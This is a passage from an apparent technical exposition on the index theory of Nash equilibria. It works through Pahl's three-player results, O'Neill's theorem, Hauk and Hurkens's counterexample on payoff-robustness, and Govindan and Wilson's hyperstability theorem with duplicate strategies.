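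The three-player game of Solan and Solan, whose mixed equilibrium we have already removed with bonuses, shows the method at work. With z, x and y again for the amounts by which players 1, 2 and 3 depart from playing a with probability 1/2, the indifference conditions are

x − y + xy = 0

y − z + yz = 0

z − x + zx = 0

The Jacobian at the origin has rows (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1). They add up to zero, which is why the sign rule gave no answer. But the rank is 2, which means that two of the equations still determine two of the unknowns. The second gives y = z/(1 + z), and the third gives x = z/(1 − z). Substituting both into the first leaves

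3z²/(1 − z²) = 0

The only solution, z = 0, is a double root. Near the equilibrium, the three equations are therefore equivalent to a single equation g(z) = 0, where g touches zero without crossing it. The index is 0, as it is at a point where a graph touches the diagonal.

In this example we can read the index off g. Pahl's general formula, which rests on a theorem by David Eisenbud and Harold Levine from 1977, also covers systems that don't reduce to one unknown. Take all power series in the unknowns, and treat two of them as equal if their difference is a combination of the polynomials, with power series as coefficients. Let A be the resulting algebra and suppose that it has finite dimension. Let I be a largest ideal of A in which any two elements have product zero. (An ideal is a subspace that also contains every multiple of its elements by elements of A.) Then

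|index| = dim A − 2 dim I

In the example, x and y are power series in z, and z² = 0 in A, so every element of A has the form c₀ + c₁z and A has dimension 2. The multiples of z form the ideal I, which has dimension 1, so the formula gives 2 − 2·1 = 0.

The formula can also give numbers above 1. The map z − z² of the complex plane has a fixed point of index +2 at 0. With z = s + it, the displacement z² has components s² − t² and 2st. Therefore s² = t² and st = 0 in the algebra A, which has basis 1, s, t and s², so dim A = 4. The multiples of s² form an ideal whose products are all zero. Any larger ideal contains an element αs + βt + γs² with α and β not both zero, and its square, (α² + β²)s², is nonzero. So dim I = 1, and the formula gives 4 − 2 = 2.

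The formula gives only the absolute value of the index, so it doesn't determine the sign of a nonzero index. Eisenbud and Levine have a second formula for the sign. The first formula also requires the algebra to have finite dimension, and this condition can fail even when the real zero is isolated. Pahl's counterexample is the pair (x² + y²)x and (x² + y²)y, which has an isolated real zero at the origin. Its algebra has infinite dimension because, over the complex numbers, x² + y² vanishes along lines through the origin.

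### Removing the equilibrium with one bonus

The reduced equation also shows which changes in payoffs destroy the equilibrium. Earlier we removed it by giving all three players a bonus for a. A bonus for player 1 alone is enough. If player 1 receives 4c for playing a, the first equation becomes x − y + xy + c = 0. The other two are the same as before, so we can make the same substitutions, and the result is

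3z²/(1 − z²) = −c

For positive c the right-hand side is negative, while the left-hand side is never negative for z between −1/2 and 1/2. The equation therefore has no root in this range, and the equilibrium disappears however small the bonus is. Every player uses both strategies near the old equilibrium, so any equilibrium there would have to correspond to a root.

If player 1 instead loses 0.04 by playing a, then c = −0.01 and there are two solutions, with z about 0.058 and −0.058. Players 1, 2 and 3 play a with probabilities 0.558, 0.561 and 0.554 at the first solution, and 0.442, 0.446 and 0.439 at the second. The function on the left crosses the value 0.01 once upwards and once downwards, so the two equilibria have opposite indices.

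Pahl remarks that the sum rule would give the index if one could show that the game's only other equilibrium is the strict one, (a, a, a), and calls this check far from straightforward. After the elimination, the check is short. The reduced equation has no root except z = 0, so there is no other equilibrium in which everyone mixes. If player 1 plays a for certain, player 3's advantage from a is 4(1/2 − x/2), which is positive, so player 3 plays a, and player 2's best reply is also a. If player 1 plays b for certain, player 2 strictly prefers a and player 3 strictly prefers b, but then player 1 would rather play a. The equations keep their form when the players change places in a cycle, so the same holds if player 2 or player 3 plays a or b for certain. The game therefore has exactly two equilibria. The strict one has index +1, so the other has index 0.

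The result carries over to larger games. Pahl lets player 1 choose first between this game and an outside option that pays −1, 2 and 7 to the three players. Player 1 gets 0 by entering and playing the mixed equilibrium, so the outside option is an inferior reply and we can delete it. The equilibrium still has index 0, although it now lies on the boundary of the set of profiles. If we instead add player 1's equal mixture of a and b as a third pure strategy, the equilibrium becomes a segment with index 0.

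Pahl also extends the method to games with an order of moves, provided that the equilibrium outcome is isolated and reaches every end of the game tree. Pahl replaces each player's strategies with a small simplex around the equilibrium and treats its corners as pure strategies. In the worked example, this gives five equations in five unknowns. Elimination leaves a simple root, so the index is +1 or −1.

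### Which integers can occur

If both players in a two-player game use all their strategies in an isolated equilibrium, its index is +1 or −1. This is because the indifference conditions are linear, and a linear system with an isolated solution has a nonzero determinant.

With three players, the equilibrium conditions contain products of probabilities, and the determinant of their Jacobian can be zero at an isolated equilibrium. Pahl's first theorem covers isolated, completely mixed equilibria where the Jacobian has full rank or one less than full rank. The index of such an equilibrium is 0, +1 or −1, and it is 0 if and only if the equilibrium is not payoff-robust.

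The first part follows from the argument we used in the example. If the rank is one less than full, we can solve all but one of the equations for all but one of the unknowns. This leaves a function g of a single variable with an isolated zero. If the lowest power in g is odd, g changes sign at the zero and the index is +1 or −1. If it is even, g keeps its sign and the index is 0. For the second part, a bonus for a strategy shifts the corresponding equation by a constant. When g keeps its sign, an arbitrarily small shift in one direction leaves the system without a solution nearby. So a tiny bonus or penalty on one strategy removes the equilibrium, as in the Solan game. Conversely, a nonzero index is known to imply payoff-robustness.

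A zero determinant doesn't imply a zero index, because the lowest power may be 3. Pahl shows that this happens in a three-player game where the players have two, three and three strategies.

When three players have two strategies each, the theorem covers every isolated, completely mixed equilibrium. The diagonal of the 3 × 3 Jacobian is zero because a player's own probability doesn't affect that player's advantage. No column is entirely zero. If one were, every term containing the corresponding unknown would also contain another unknown, so we could change the first one alone without violating any equation, and the equilibrium would not be isolated. If the rank were 1, all columns would be nonzero multiples of one vector, and the zeros on the diagonal would make every entry of that vector zero, which is impossible. So the rank is at least 2.

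The index has no bound once the rank can fall short by two. Pahl's second theorem is that every integer is the index of an isolated, completely mixed equilibrium of some three-player game. The proof starts from maps of the plane such as zⁿ, whose zero has degree n, and turns them into games using a construction from Datta's *Universality of Nash equilibria* (2003). That paper had already announced that isolated equilibria can have any degree.

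A player's indifference conditions contain products of different players' probabilities but no squares, so they cannot express an equation like t² = 1/9 directly. Datta's construction solves this by adding conditions. If t is a probability of player 1, we introduce a probability c of player 2 and require c = t and tc = 1/9. Both can be indifference conditions for player 3. Repeating this, with constants that keep all the numbers between 0 and 1, encodes any polynomial system. Pahl checks that converting the polynomials into a game preserves the degree, including its sign.

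Pahl leaves open whether a completely mixed equilibrium can have index 0 and still be payoff-robust. Larger components can have both properties, but the known example involves an outside option and lies on the boundary of the set of profiles. By the results above, an isolated equilibrium of this kind would need at least three players and a Jacobian whose rank is at least two below full. If there are exactly three players, at least one of them would need three or more strategies.

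Pahl expects that such an equilibrium exists. Datta's construction, which turns a polynomial system into a game, may not produce one even from a system whose zero has degree 0 but survives small changes of the coefficients. The game may have many more payoffs than the system has coefficients, and changing those payoffs can break conditions such as c = t, so the equilibrium may vanish.

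## What a zero index implies in the game as given

A component with nonzero index is payoff-robust. If the index is 0, an arbitrarily small change to the best-reply correspondence can always remove the fixed points near the component, but small changes to the payoffs sometimes cannot.

### O'Neill's theorem

Barrett O'Neill proved in *Essential Sets and Fixed Points* (1953) that a component of fixed points is topologically essential if and only if its index is nonzero. The homotopy property directly implies that a component with nonzero index is essential. To prove the converse, we need to show that if a component has index 0, some nearby map has no fixed points near the component.

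O'Neill's full result is stronger. Suppose the space has at least two dimensions and C is a component with index c. For any finite set of points in C, and any integers assigned to them that add up to c, there is a map as close to the original as we like whose only fixed points near C are those points, with those integers as their indices. If c = 0, we may choose no points, so the map has no fixed points near C. If c = 1, we may choose any single point of C. McLennan shows that when the index is nonzero, no proper closed subset of the component is topologically essential.

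The full result fails on an interval, where the signs of neighbouring crossings must alternate, but we can still remove a component of index 0. The displacement has the same sign on both sides of the component, so we can join the displacement's values on the two sides by a straight line that never reaches zero. Govindan and Wilson mention that Albrecht Dold described a space where O'Neill's construction fails, but it works for manifolds with boundary and also for the set of profiles Σ.

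### How to remove fixed points of total index 0

If a map f of the plane has displacement d(x, y) = (x², y), its only fixed point is (0, 0). This point has index 0 because adding a small positive number to x² leaves the displacement with no zeros.

We draw a circle of radius r around this point and attach the arrow d(x, y) to each of its points. Since x² is never negative, no arrow points to the left. As we go once around the circle, the arrow swings back and forth without completing a turn. The degree of d on the disc is the net number of turns, which is 0.

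Now keep d on the circle and outside it, but inside the circle use

d′(x, y) = (r² − y², y)

On the circle, x² = r² − y², so the two formulas agree there. Inside, d′ is never zero, because its second component is zero only when y = 0, and the first component is then r². The map (x, y) ↦ (x, y) − d′(x, y) therefore has no fixed point, and it differs from f by at most r². A smaller circle gives a map even closer to f.

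The general argument has the same structure. Let C be a component of the fixed points of a continuous map f, with index 0 and away from the boundary of the space, and let η be a small positive number.

1. Choose a connected region V that contains C and no other fixed points, such that the displacement d is shorter than η everywhere in V. This is possible because d is continuous and equals zero on C.
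2. On the boundary of V, d is nonzero and so has a direction, which is a point on the unit sphere. This gives a map from the boundary to the sphere. Its degree is the index of f over V, which is 0.
3. Extend the directions from the boundary to all of V. By a theorem of Heinz Hopf, a continuous map from the boundary of a connected m-dimensional region to the (m − 1)-dimensional sphere extends to the whole region if and only if its degree is 0.
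4. Choose a positive length for each direction, below η everywhere in V and equal to the length of d on the boundary. Together, the directions and lengths form a new displacement d′ that is never zero.
5. Replace f(x) by x − d′(x) inside V. Both displacements are shorter than η there, so the new map is within 2η of f, and it has no fixed point in V.

If V is a disc in the plane, we can carry out step 3 by hand. Degree 0 means we can assign an angle θ to the direction at each boundary point so that θ varies continuously and returns to its starting value after one trip round the circle. At a point a fraction s of the way from the centre to a boundary point with angle θ, we then choose the direction with angle sθ. If the degree were 1, θ would be 360 degrees larger after the trip, so sθ would jump somewhere on each smaller circle.

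Step 1 uses the connectedness of C, and the entry game with a bonus of 0.05 for r shows why. That game has an equilibrium of index +1 at (Out, r) and one of index −1 at (0.05, 2/3). The indices sum to 0, but each equilibrium is topologically essential. Any connected region that contains both also contains points where the displacement isn't small, so we can't remove the pair by an arbitrarily small change.

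### The version for best replies

BR jumps, so a map close to BR can move a profile near a component a long way. In the entry game, the profile (0.02, 0.3) is close to the Out segment, and the best reply to it is (0, 1). But player 1 loses only 0.022 and player 2 only 0.014 by keeping their current strategies.

Govindan and colleagues use this to shrink the displacement, the difference between the map's value at a profile and the profile itself. They start with a continuous map whose values are μ-replies. Close enough to the component, each profile σ is a μ-reply to itself, so we can move the map's value at σ most of the way towards σ. The new value is still a μ-reply because it is a mixture of two μ-replies. The move multiplies the displacement by a small positive number, so the fixed points stay the same.

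Many components lie on the edge of Σ, which causes another difficulty. At a point of the square with p = 0, a new displacement with a positive first component would make p negative, however short the displacement is. Govindan and colleagues therefore first mix every value of the map with a small amount of one profile that gives every strategy positive probability. The fixed points then lie strictly inside Σ, and a short enough displacement cannot lead outside it. McLennan instead carries out the construction in a slightly larger convex set and squeezes that set back onto Σ.

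After these preparations, steps 2 to 4 apply. New values close enough to σ are still μ-replies, so the final map is as close to BR as we like. Govindan and Wilson state the result as a corollary of McLennan's theorem: if a component has index 0 and U is an admissible neighbourhood of it, then every neighbourhood of the graph of BR contains the graph of a continuous map from Σ to itself with no fixed point in U.

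For the Out segment we have already seen such a map, and it happened to come from a nearby game.

### Why a nearby map need not come from a nearby game

In a game, a player's best reply depends only on what the other players do. The maps we have just constructed lack this property, because when we move a map's value towards σ, each player's new strategy depends on that player's current strategy, and close to the component it depends on little else. Hopf's theorem doesn't help, because it doesn't restrict which coordinates the extended directions depend on.

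A game also has few payoffs to adjust (24 if one player has four strategies and the other has three), whereas the displacement from Hopf's theorem can be any continuous function.

An intermediate step in Govindan and Wilson's proof about equivalent games makes the difference clearer. They look for small bonuses g(σ) that vary continuously with the profile σ, such that no σ in U is an equilibrium of the game with the bonuses g(σ). Each profile in U then fails to be an equilibrium of some nearby game, but different profiles may need different games. Showing that a component is not payoff-robust requires a single nearby game with no equilibrium in U.

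### Hauk and Hurkens's game

Wilson and Govindan conjectured in *A sufficient condition for invariance of essential components* (1996), and in two papers the following year, that a component is payoff-robust if and only if its index is nonzero. Hauk and Hurkens refuted it in *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability* (1999) with the following game. Player 1 either takes an outside option, which pays both players 0, or goes in. If player 1 goes in, the players choose simultaneously, player 1 among T, M and B and player 2 among L, C and R.

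| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **T** | 5, 4 | −15, 0 | −11, 2 |
| **M** | −23, 0 | −1, 8 | 3, 1 |
| **B** | −1, 2 | −21, −2 | 1, 3 |

The profile (T, L) is a strict equilibrium, so its index is +1. Against L, player 1 earns 5 from T and at most 0 from any other strategy. Against T, player 2 earns 4 from L and at most 2 from any other strategy.

The game after entry, taken on its own, has five equilibria, which give player 1 payoffs of 5, −1, −1/3, −7 and −25/3. Only (T, L), with a payoff of 5, gives more than the outside option's 0. If player 1 both stayed out and entered with positive probability in some equilibrium of the full game, entering would also have to give 0. Since player 2's choice matters only after entry, the players' strategies after entry would then form an equilibrium with a payoff of exactly 0 for player 1, and there is none. Player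 1 therefore stays out for certain in every equilibrium other than (T, L).

Staying out is optimal when T, M and B all earn at most 0. If player 2 plays L, C and R with probabilities a, b and c, this means

5a ≤ 15b + 11c

3c ≤ 23a + b

c ≤ a + 21b

In the triangle of player 2's mixed strategies, these conditions define a hexagon. The hexagon is connected, so the game has exactly two components, and the Out component has index 1 − 1 = 0.

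### Why small payoff changes leave an equilibrium near Out

Let e_L, e_C and e_R be small amounts, positive or negative, that we add to player 2's payoffs after Out. The other payoffs determine the corners of the hexagon and player 2's preferences after entry. We can ignore small changes to them, because these changes move everything slightly without altering the pattern below.

If e_L, e_C and e_R are not equal, an equilibrium near the component needs player 1 to enter just often enough to make player 2 indifferent again, or it needs player 2 to use only the strategies with the largest bonus. Except in special cases, this is possible only at the corners of the hexagon, P₁ to P₆. For example, player 2 uses L and C at P₁, where player 1 is indifferent between T and Out. If player 1 plays T with probability t, L and C earn the same when

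4t + (1 − t) e_L = (1 − t) e_C

This gives t = (e_C − e_L)/(4 + e_C − e_L), which requires e_C ≥ e_L. R must also earn no more than C, which requires e_L + e_C ≥ 2e_R. The same calculation for the other corners gives the full list. The indices follow from Shapley's formula and the sum over the component, and they apply when the inequalities are strict.

| Corner | Probabilities of L, C, R | Player 1 mixes Out with | Equilibrium near this corner when | Index |
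|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 3/4, 1/4, 0 | T | e_C ≥ e_L and e_L + e_C ≥ 2e_R | −1 |
| P₂ | 11/16, 0, 5/16 | T | e_R ≥ e_L and 2e_R ≥ e_L + e_C | −1 |
| P₃ | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | B | e_L ≥ e_R and 5e_L ≥ 4e_R + e_C | −1 |
| P₄ | 31/282, 10/282, 241/282 | M and B | 5e_L ≥ 4e_R + e_C and 7e_L + e_C ≥ 8e_R | +1 |
| P₅ | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | M | e_R ≥ e_C and 8e_R ≥ 7e_L + e_C | +1 |
| P₆ | 0, 1, 0 | nothing | e_C ≥ e_L and e_C ≥ e_R | +1 |

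The first three corners alone cover every possible choice of bonuses:

- Suppose e_R ≥ e_L. If 2e_R ≥ e_L + e_C, there is an equilibrium near P₂. Otherwise e_C > 2e_R − e_L ≥ e_L, so there is one near P₁.
- Suppose e_L > e_R. If 5e_L ≥ 4e_R + e_C, there is an equilibrium near P₃. Otherwise e_C > 5e_L − 4e_R > e_L, and e_L + e_C > 2e_R, so there is one near P₁.

The Out component is therefore payoff-robust, although its index is 0.

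In the entry game, a bonus for l after Out removed every equilibrium near the segment, but here an equilibrium can survive a bonus for L. Suppose e_L = 0.01 and the other two are 0. If player 2 switched to L, player 1 would enter with T. But there is an equilibrium in which player 1 plays B with probability 0.0099 and otherwise stays out. Against B, R earns 1 more than L, which offsets the bonus, so player 2 is willing to play L and R with probability 1/2 each. Against this mixture, player 1 earns 0 from B and −3 from T, so player 1 has no reason to enter with T.

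### Turns that cancel

The equilibria of index −1 and those of index +1 always appear together near the component, and their number depends on the bonuses.

| Bonuses for L, C, R (in hundredths) | Equilibria of index −1 | Equilibria of index +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | P₃ | P₄ |
| 0, 1, 0 | P₁ | P₆ |
| 0, 0, 1 | P₂ | P₅ |
| 1, 2, 0 | P₁, P₃ | P₄, P₆ |

Hauk and Hurkens explain the zero index geometrically. Only the differences between the bonuses matter, so we can plot a choice of bonuses as the point (e_L − e_C, e_R − e_C) in the plane. Its distance from the origin measures the size of the change, and its direction determines which corners have equilibria nearby. Each corner covers a range of directions, and the ranges of neighbouring corners meet at a common direction.

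As we go round the hexagon from P₁ to P₃, the direction turns clockwise by about 399 degrees, which is more than a full turn. From P₄ to P₆ it turns anticlockwise by the same amount. The two turns cancel, so the degree is 0. But a curve that goes all the way round the origin and back crosses every ray from the origin, so every direction has an equilibrium. The index measures only the net number of turns, whereas payoff-robustness depends on whether any direction is missing.

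This cannot happen in a generic game with an outside option for player 1 if player 2 has only two strategies. Only the sign of one difference between bonuses matters, so there are two directions to consider instead of a circle of them. The component is a segment, and each end has a nearby equilibrium for exactly one of the two signs. The index is 0 only if that sign is the same for both ends, and then there is no equilibrium nearby for the other sign, as in the entry game.

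### A bonus that depends on player 2's own mixture

By O'Neill's theorem, some arbitrarily small change in the best-reply correspondence does remove the Out component of Hauk and Hurkens's game. We can use the table of bonuses to find one. A bonus for L leaves equilibria only near P₃ and P₄, where player 2 plays R at least half the time, and a bonus for C leaves them only near P₁ and P₆, where player 2 never plays R.

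Suppose player 2's bonus depends on the probability that player 2 plays R. If this probability is below 0.35, player 2 gets a small bonus ε for playing L after Out. If it is above 0.45, the bonus is for C instead. In between, the bonus shifts gradually from L to C. In any equilibrium of the game with a fixed split of the bonus, the probability of R is either 0 or at least 1/2, which is outside the range where that split applies. No profile near the component is an equilibrium under the bonuses that apply to it, however small ε is.

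Assigning to each profile the best replies under its own bonuses gives a correspondence with convex values that is close to BR and has no fixed point near the component. But it isn't the best-reply correspondence of any game. A payoff table can make player 2's bonus depend on which pure strategies the players use, but not on player 2's mixing probabilities. A table must use the same three bonuses at every profile, and each choice of three leaves an equilibrium at some corner.

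### Which parts of a component survive

Perturbing payoffs also differs from perturbing maps in that it can favour some parts of a component over others. By O'Neill's theorem, a nearby map can have its fixed points anywhere in the component, so no part has a special role. In Hauk and Hurkens's game, however, there is an equilibrium near P₁, P₂ or P₃ for every choice of bonuses, so these three corners form a payoff-robust set on their own. The sets {P₂, P₃, P₆}, {P₃, P₅, P₆} and {P₄, P₅, P₆} are also payoff-robust. None of these four sets remains payoff-robust if we remove a corner.

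The same difference appears when the index is nonzero. In the variant of the entry game where the Out segment has index +1, a nearby map can have its only fixed point in the middle of the segment, but the bonuses for l and r select only its two ends.

The conjecture does hold for some equilibria, including those covered by Pahl's first theorem on completely mixed equilibria. In Hauk and Hurkens's game, the component is no longer robust once one suitable duplicate strategy is added for player 2.

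## What a zero index implies once duplicate strategies are allowed

The Out component of Hauk and Hurkens's game has index 0 but is payoff-robust. That robustness depends on how the game is written. If player 2's pure strategies also include a certain mixture of L and C, an arbitrarily small payoff bonus removes every equilibrium near the component. Govindan and Wilson proved that, for any component of index 0, small payoff perturbations can similarly remove all nearby equilibria once duplicate strategies are added, although the number of added strategies may have to grow as the perturbation shrinks. It is still unknown whether a fixed number is enough in general.

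### Equivalent games

Adding a duplicate strategy doesn't change what any player can achieve. For example, a player who can already toss a coin to choose between l and r gains nothing from a third strategy that does the same.

Two games are equivalent if deleting duplicate strategies from both leaves the same game, apart from the strategies' names. Govindan and Wilson call the remaining game the reduced form. Each profile of a game corresponds to one profile of its reduced form, so we can say that an equilibrium of a larger game is near a component of the smaller one.

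Kohlberg and Mertens argued that a theory of rational play should select equivalent equilibria in equivalent games, since otherwise its predictions would depend on how the game is presented. In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, Govindan and Wilson (2025) show that, for games that come from a tree with generic payoffs, a strengthened form of such invariance axioms characterises the components with nonzero index.

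### Two orders of quantifiers

Let C be a component of the Nash equilibria of a game G, and let O be an open set that contains C. A tolerance δ > 0 works for an equivalent game G′ if every game with the same strategies as G′ and payoffs within δ of those of G′ has an equilibrium that corresponds to a profile in O.

| Property of C | Requirement | What would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff-robust | For every O, some δ works for G | Arbitrarily small changes to G that leave no equilibrium in O |
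| Hyperstable | For every O and every equivalent G′, some δ works for G′ | One equivalent game, with arbitrarily small changes to it that leave no equilibrium in O |
| Uniformly hyperstable | For every O, some δ works for all equivalent G′ | For each δ, an equivalent game and a change of at most δ that leaves no equilibrium in O |

Hyperstability allows δ to depend on the equivalent game, so δ may shrink toward zero as the number of duplicates grows. Uniform hyperstability requires a single δ, chosen in advance, for all equivalent games. A uniformly hyperstable component is therefore hyperstable, and a hyperstable component is payoff-robust.

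Papers use different names for these properties. Govindan and Wilson's 2004 draft defines "hyperstable" with δ chosen first, so its main theorem, that a component is hyperstable if and only if its index is nonzero, is about the uniform property. The published 2005 version calls this property "uniformly hyperstable". Hauk and Hurkens use the weaker property and also require a hyperstable set to be minimal, so it can be smaller than a component.

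### How one duplicate undoes Hauk and Hurkens's component

In Hauk and Hurkens's game, player 1 stays out for a payoff of 0 or enters with T, M or B, and player 2 chooses L, C or R. Hauk and Hurkens add a strategy z for player 2 that is equivalent to playing L with probability 61/81 and C with probability 20/81. Against z, player 1 earns 5/81 from T, −1423/81 from M and −481/81 from B. Hauk and Hurkens then add a bonus ε > 0 to player 2's payoff at (Out, z), leave all other payoffs unchanged, and prove that (T, L) is now the only equilibrium, however small ε is.

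When player 1 stays out, z is player 2's best strategy, and T earns slightly more than 0 against z, so player 1 enters. In the original game, a bonus for L also tempted player 1 to enter, but an equilibrium survived elsewhere on the hexagon, in which player 1 occasionally entered with another strategy. We have to check that no equilibrium survives in a similar way here.

Suppose first that player 2 never uses R. Then Out strictly dominates M and B, so player 1 uses only Out and T. Strategy z is better than C against both, so player 2 uses only L and z. T earns more than 0 against both L and z, so player 1 plays T and player 2 plays L.

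Now suppose player 2 uses R. Every equilibrium other than (T, L) in which player 1 always enters would give player 1 less than 0, so player 1 must use Out and earn exactly 0.

- Player 1 doesn't use T. T earns 0, with no other strategy earning more, only against the mixtures between the corners P₁ and P₂ of the hexagon. M and B earn less than 0 there, so player 1 would use only T and Out, and z is better than R against both.
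- Player 2 doesn't use L. Against M and B, R earns 1 more than L, and against Out they earn the same. R mixed with a little z is therefore better than L against all three.
- Player 1 uses both M and B. If player 1 used only Out, player 2 would play z. If player 1 used Out and M, C mixed with a little z would be better than R. If player 1 used Out and B, R mixed with a little z would be better than C, so player 2 would use only R and z. But when B earns 0 against a mixture of R and z, M earns more than 0.

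Out, M and B all earn 0 only at the corner P₄, where player 2 plays L, C and R with probabilities 31/282, 10/282 and 241/282. Since player 2 doesn't use the pure strategy L, all the probability on L has to come from z, which contains L and C in the ratio 61 to 20. Enough z to put 31/282 on L therefore puts about 10.16/282 on C, which is more than the 10/282 that P₄ requires, so player 2 can't produce P₄.

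The fractions in z look odd because the ratio of C to L has to fall in a narrow range. It must be below 1/3 for T to earn more than 0 against z, and above 10/31 ≈ 0.323 to put P₄ out of reach. In z it is 20/61 ≈ 0.328.

Because the same strategy z works for every ε, a single equivalent game is enough to show that the component is not hyperstable, and hyperstability is the weaker of the two properties.

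Without z, player 2's bonus after Out is a linear function of the probabilities of L, C and R. When z is added as a strategy, a player 2 who wants to play L, C and R with probabilities a, b and c puts as much weight as possible on z. That weight is the smaller of 81a/61 and 81b/20, so the bonus is ε times a roof-shaped function that peaks at z. Adding duplicate strategies can therefore make the bonus depend nonlinearly on the mixture.

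### The theorem for uniform hyperstability

Govindan and Wilson proved in 2005 that the connected uniformly hyperstable sets of a finite game are exactly its topologically essential components. By O'Neill's theorem, these are the components with nonzero index. In their 2004 draft, they describe the result as a generalisation of von Schemde's result for two-player games with an outside option.

One half, that components with nonzero index are uniformly hyperstable, follows from the D/2 bound, which is the same however many duplicates one adds.

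For the other half, let C have index 0, let U be a small closed neighbourhood of C that contains no other equilibria, and fix any δ > 0. Govindan and Wilson construct an equivalent game and change its payoffs by at most δ so that no equilibrium corresponds to a profile in U. They start from a continuous map h that has no fixed point in U and whose values are nearly best replies. Such a map exists because C has index 0. However, a player's reply under h may depend on that player's own strategy, and h may vary in ways that no payoff table reproduces.

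### Step 1: replies that ignore one's own strategy

In the enlarged game, the players are arranged in a circle, and each player chooses a pair of strategies, one for themselves and one for the next player. The second choice does not affect any payoff, so the new strategies are duplicates.

With two players, let p and q be the probabilities that determine the payoffs, as in the entry game. Let q̂ be player 1's copy of q and p̂ player 2's copy of p. Write h₁ and h₂ for the two players' parts of h. The new map gives

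- player 1 the strategy h₁(p̂, q) and the copy q,
- player 2 the strategy h₂(p, q̂) and the copy p.

Each player's reply now depends only on what the other player chooses. The replies are still nearly best, because whether a strategy is a nearly best reply for player 1 depends on q and not on p or p̂.

At a fixed point of the new map, the copies are accurate, so p̂ = p and q̂ = q. Then p = h₁(p, q) and q = h₂(p, q), so (p, q) is a fixed point of h. Since h has no fixed point in U, the new map has none that corresponds to a profile in U.

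### Step 2: small bonuses that produce these replies

The next task is to find small bonuses g(σ), continuous in the profile σ, such that no σ in U is an equilibrium of the game with the bonuses g(σ). By step 1, each player's bonuses need to depend only on the other players' strategies.

Govindan and Wilson divide each player's set of mixed strategies into very small simplices, or cells, and add every vertex to the game as a pure strategy. They approximate h by a map that sends the vertices of a still finer subdivision to vertices of these cells. For a given profile σ, this map picks out each player's intended replies, which are a few vertices of a single cell near h(σ).

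Each bonus has two parts. The first raises every intended reply to the best payoff available against σ, without raising any other strategy above that payoff. The second gives the intended replies a little more. All of a player's best replies are therefore mixtures of intended replies, so they lie in a cell that also contains that player's part of h(σ).

The map h has no fixed point in U, so it moves every profile in U by more than some distance α > 0. If the cells are smaller than α, no σ in U is an equilibrium under its own bonuses, because such a σ would lie in the same cells as h(σ) and so within α of it.

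The bonuses are small because the intended replies were already nearly best. Let M again bound the rate at which payoffs change with the profile. Govindan and Wilson make the cells smaller than η = δ/(16M). The first part of the bonus is then at most 6Mη and the second at most 2Mη, so the total is at most δ/2.

### Step 3: turning the bonuses into ordinary payoffs

A payoff table can't contain a bonus that varies freely with the other players' probabilities. If player 2 has only the strategies l and r, any bonus for player 1 has an expected value of the form a + bq, where q is player 2's mixing probability. Adding mixtures of l and r to player 2's list as pure strategies relaxes this restriction. Suppose the list contains the mixtures q = 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and the table gives player 1 a bonus for L only against the strategy 1/2. If player 2 mixes only neighbouring strategies on the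 list, the expected bonus rises linearly from 0 at q = 1/4 to its peak at q = 1/2, then falls linearly to 0 at q = 3/4. With enough added mixtures, such bonuses can approximate any continuous function of q.

However, player 2 could also produce q = 3/8 by mixing 0 and 1, and player 1 would then receive no bonus. Govindan and Wilson prevent this with a tiny penalty on each vertex, proportional to a convex function γ. In the example, we can let γ equal q² at the vertices. Three ways to play q = 3/8 then incur the following penalties.

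| Vertices that player 2 mixes | Probabilities | Average of γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 and 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.156 |
| 0 and 1/2 | 1/4, 3/4 | 0.188 |
| 0 and 1 | 5/8, 3/8 | 0.375 |

These three ways are otherwise equivalent, so player 2 strictly prefers the neighbouring vertices. In higher dimensions, γ is a convex function that is linear on each cell of a subdivision and bends wherever two cells meet. A player who plays a mixed strategy minimizes the expected value of γ by using only the vertices of the cell that contains the strategy.

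In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, every player therefore stays within one cell, and the expected bonuses are those from step 2. Suppose that some equilibrium corresponds to a profile in U for arbitrarily small penalties. As the penalty tends to 0, a sequence of these equilibria converges to a profile in U that is an equilibrium under its own bonuses, which step 2 rules out. So no such equilibrium exists when the penalty is small enough. The bonuses and the penalty each change payoffs by at most δ/2, so the total change is at most δ.

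The general proof provides an equivalent game for each δ, but no single game that works for every δ. This is why the theorem is about uniform hyperstability. In the entry game without R, for example, M is at least 3, because player 1's payoff from L is 3q. With δ = 0.01, the cells must be shorter than 0.01/48, so one edge of a strategy set needs about 4,800 of them. With δ = 0.001, it needs about 48,000. The entry game doesn't need this subdivision, because one bonus for l removes the component.

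### Hyperstability without uniformity

Hauk and Hurkens asked whether a component that is payoff-robust in every equivalent game can have index 0. The size of payoff change such a component could survive would depend on the equivalent game, and would shrink towards 0 as the number of duplicate strategies grew.

Pahl and Pimienta proved that this is impossible in two-player games that come from a tree with generic payoffs. In these games, all equilibria in a component lead to the same outcome and differ only in what players would do at positions that play never reaches. They illustrate their approach on the entry game, using a chance move of probability ε and the excluded game, which for the outcome Out is the simultaneous choice after entry.

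Suppose a chance move makes a decision to stay out take effect only with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, both players end up in the excluded game anyway. Player 1 has to plan for this, so Out splits into two strategies, "Out, otherwise L" and "Out, otherwise R", which are duplicates when ε = 0. For small ε, the new game is therefore a small perturbation of a game equivalent to the entry game, with payoffs that differ by at most 2ε.

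Near the Out component, player 1's attempts to stay out almost always succeed, and the players' remaining choices must form an equilibrium of the excluded game. That game has three equilibria. In (L, l), player 1 gets 3 and so would rather enter. In the other two, (R, r) and the mixed equilibrium, player 1 gets 1 and 3/4 respectively, and so stays out. These two equilibria have indices +1 and −1, which sum to 0, the index of the Out segment.

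These two equilibria disappear if player 2 earns 4 more from l in the game that follows the chance move. That game's payoffs count only with weight ε, so this changes the whole game only slightly. Now l is strictly better than r for player 2 whether player 1 tries to stay out or enters with L. R is still strictly dominated, so player 2 plays l, player 1 enters with L, and no equilibrium remains near Out.

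The list of strategies is the same for every ε, and only the probability of the chance move shrinks. The same is true of z in Hauk and Hurkens's game. Suppose that player 1 enters with probability t and that player 2's bonuses after Out are ε times a fixed list b. Dividing player 2's expected payoffs by (1 − t)ε shows that player 2's best replies depend only on b, how player 1 enters, and the ratio t/((1 − t)ε). If we make ε ten times smaller, the same mixtures of player 2 appear in equilibrium with an entry probability about ten times smaller, so the list of strategies does not need to become finer.

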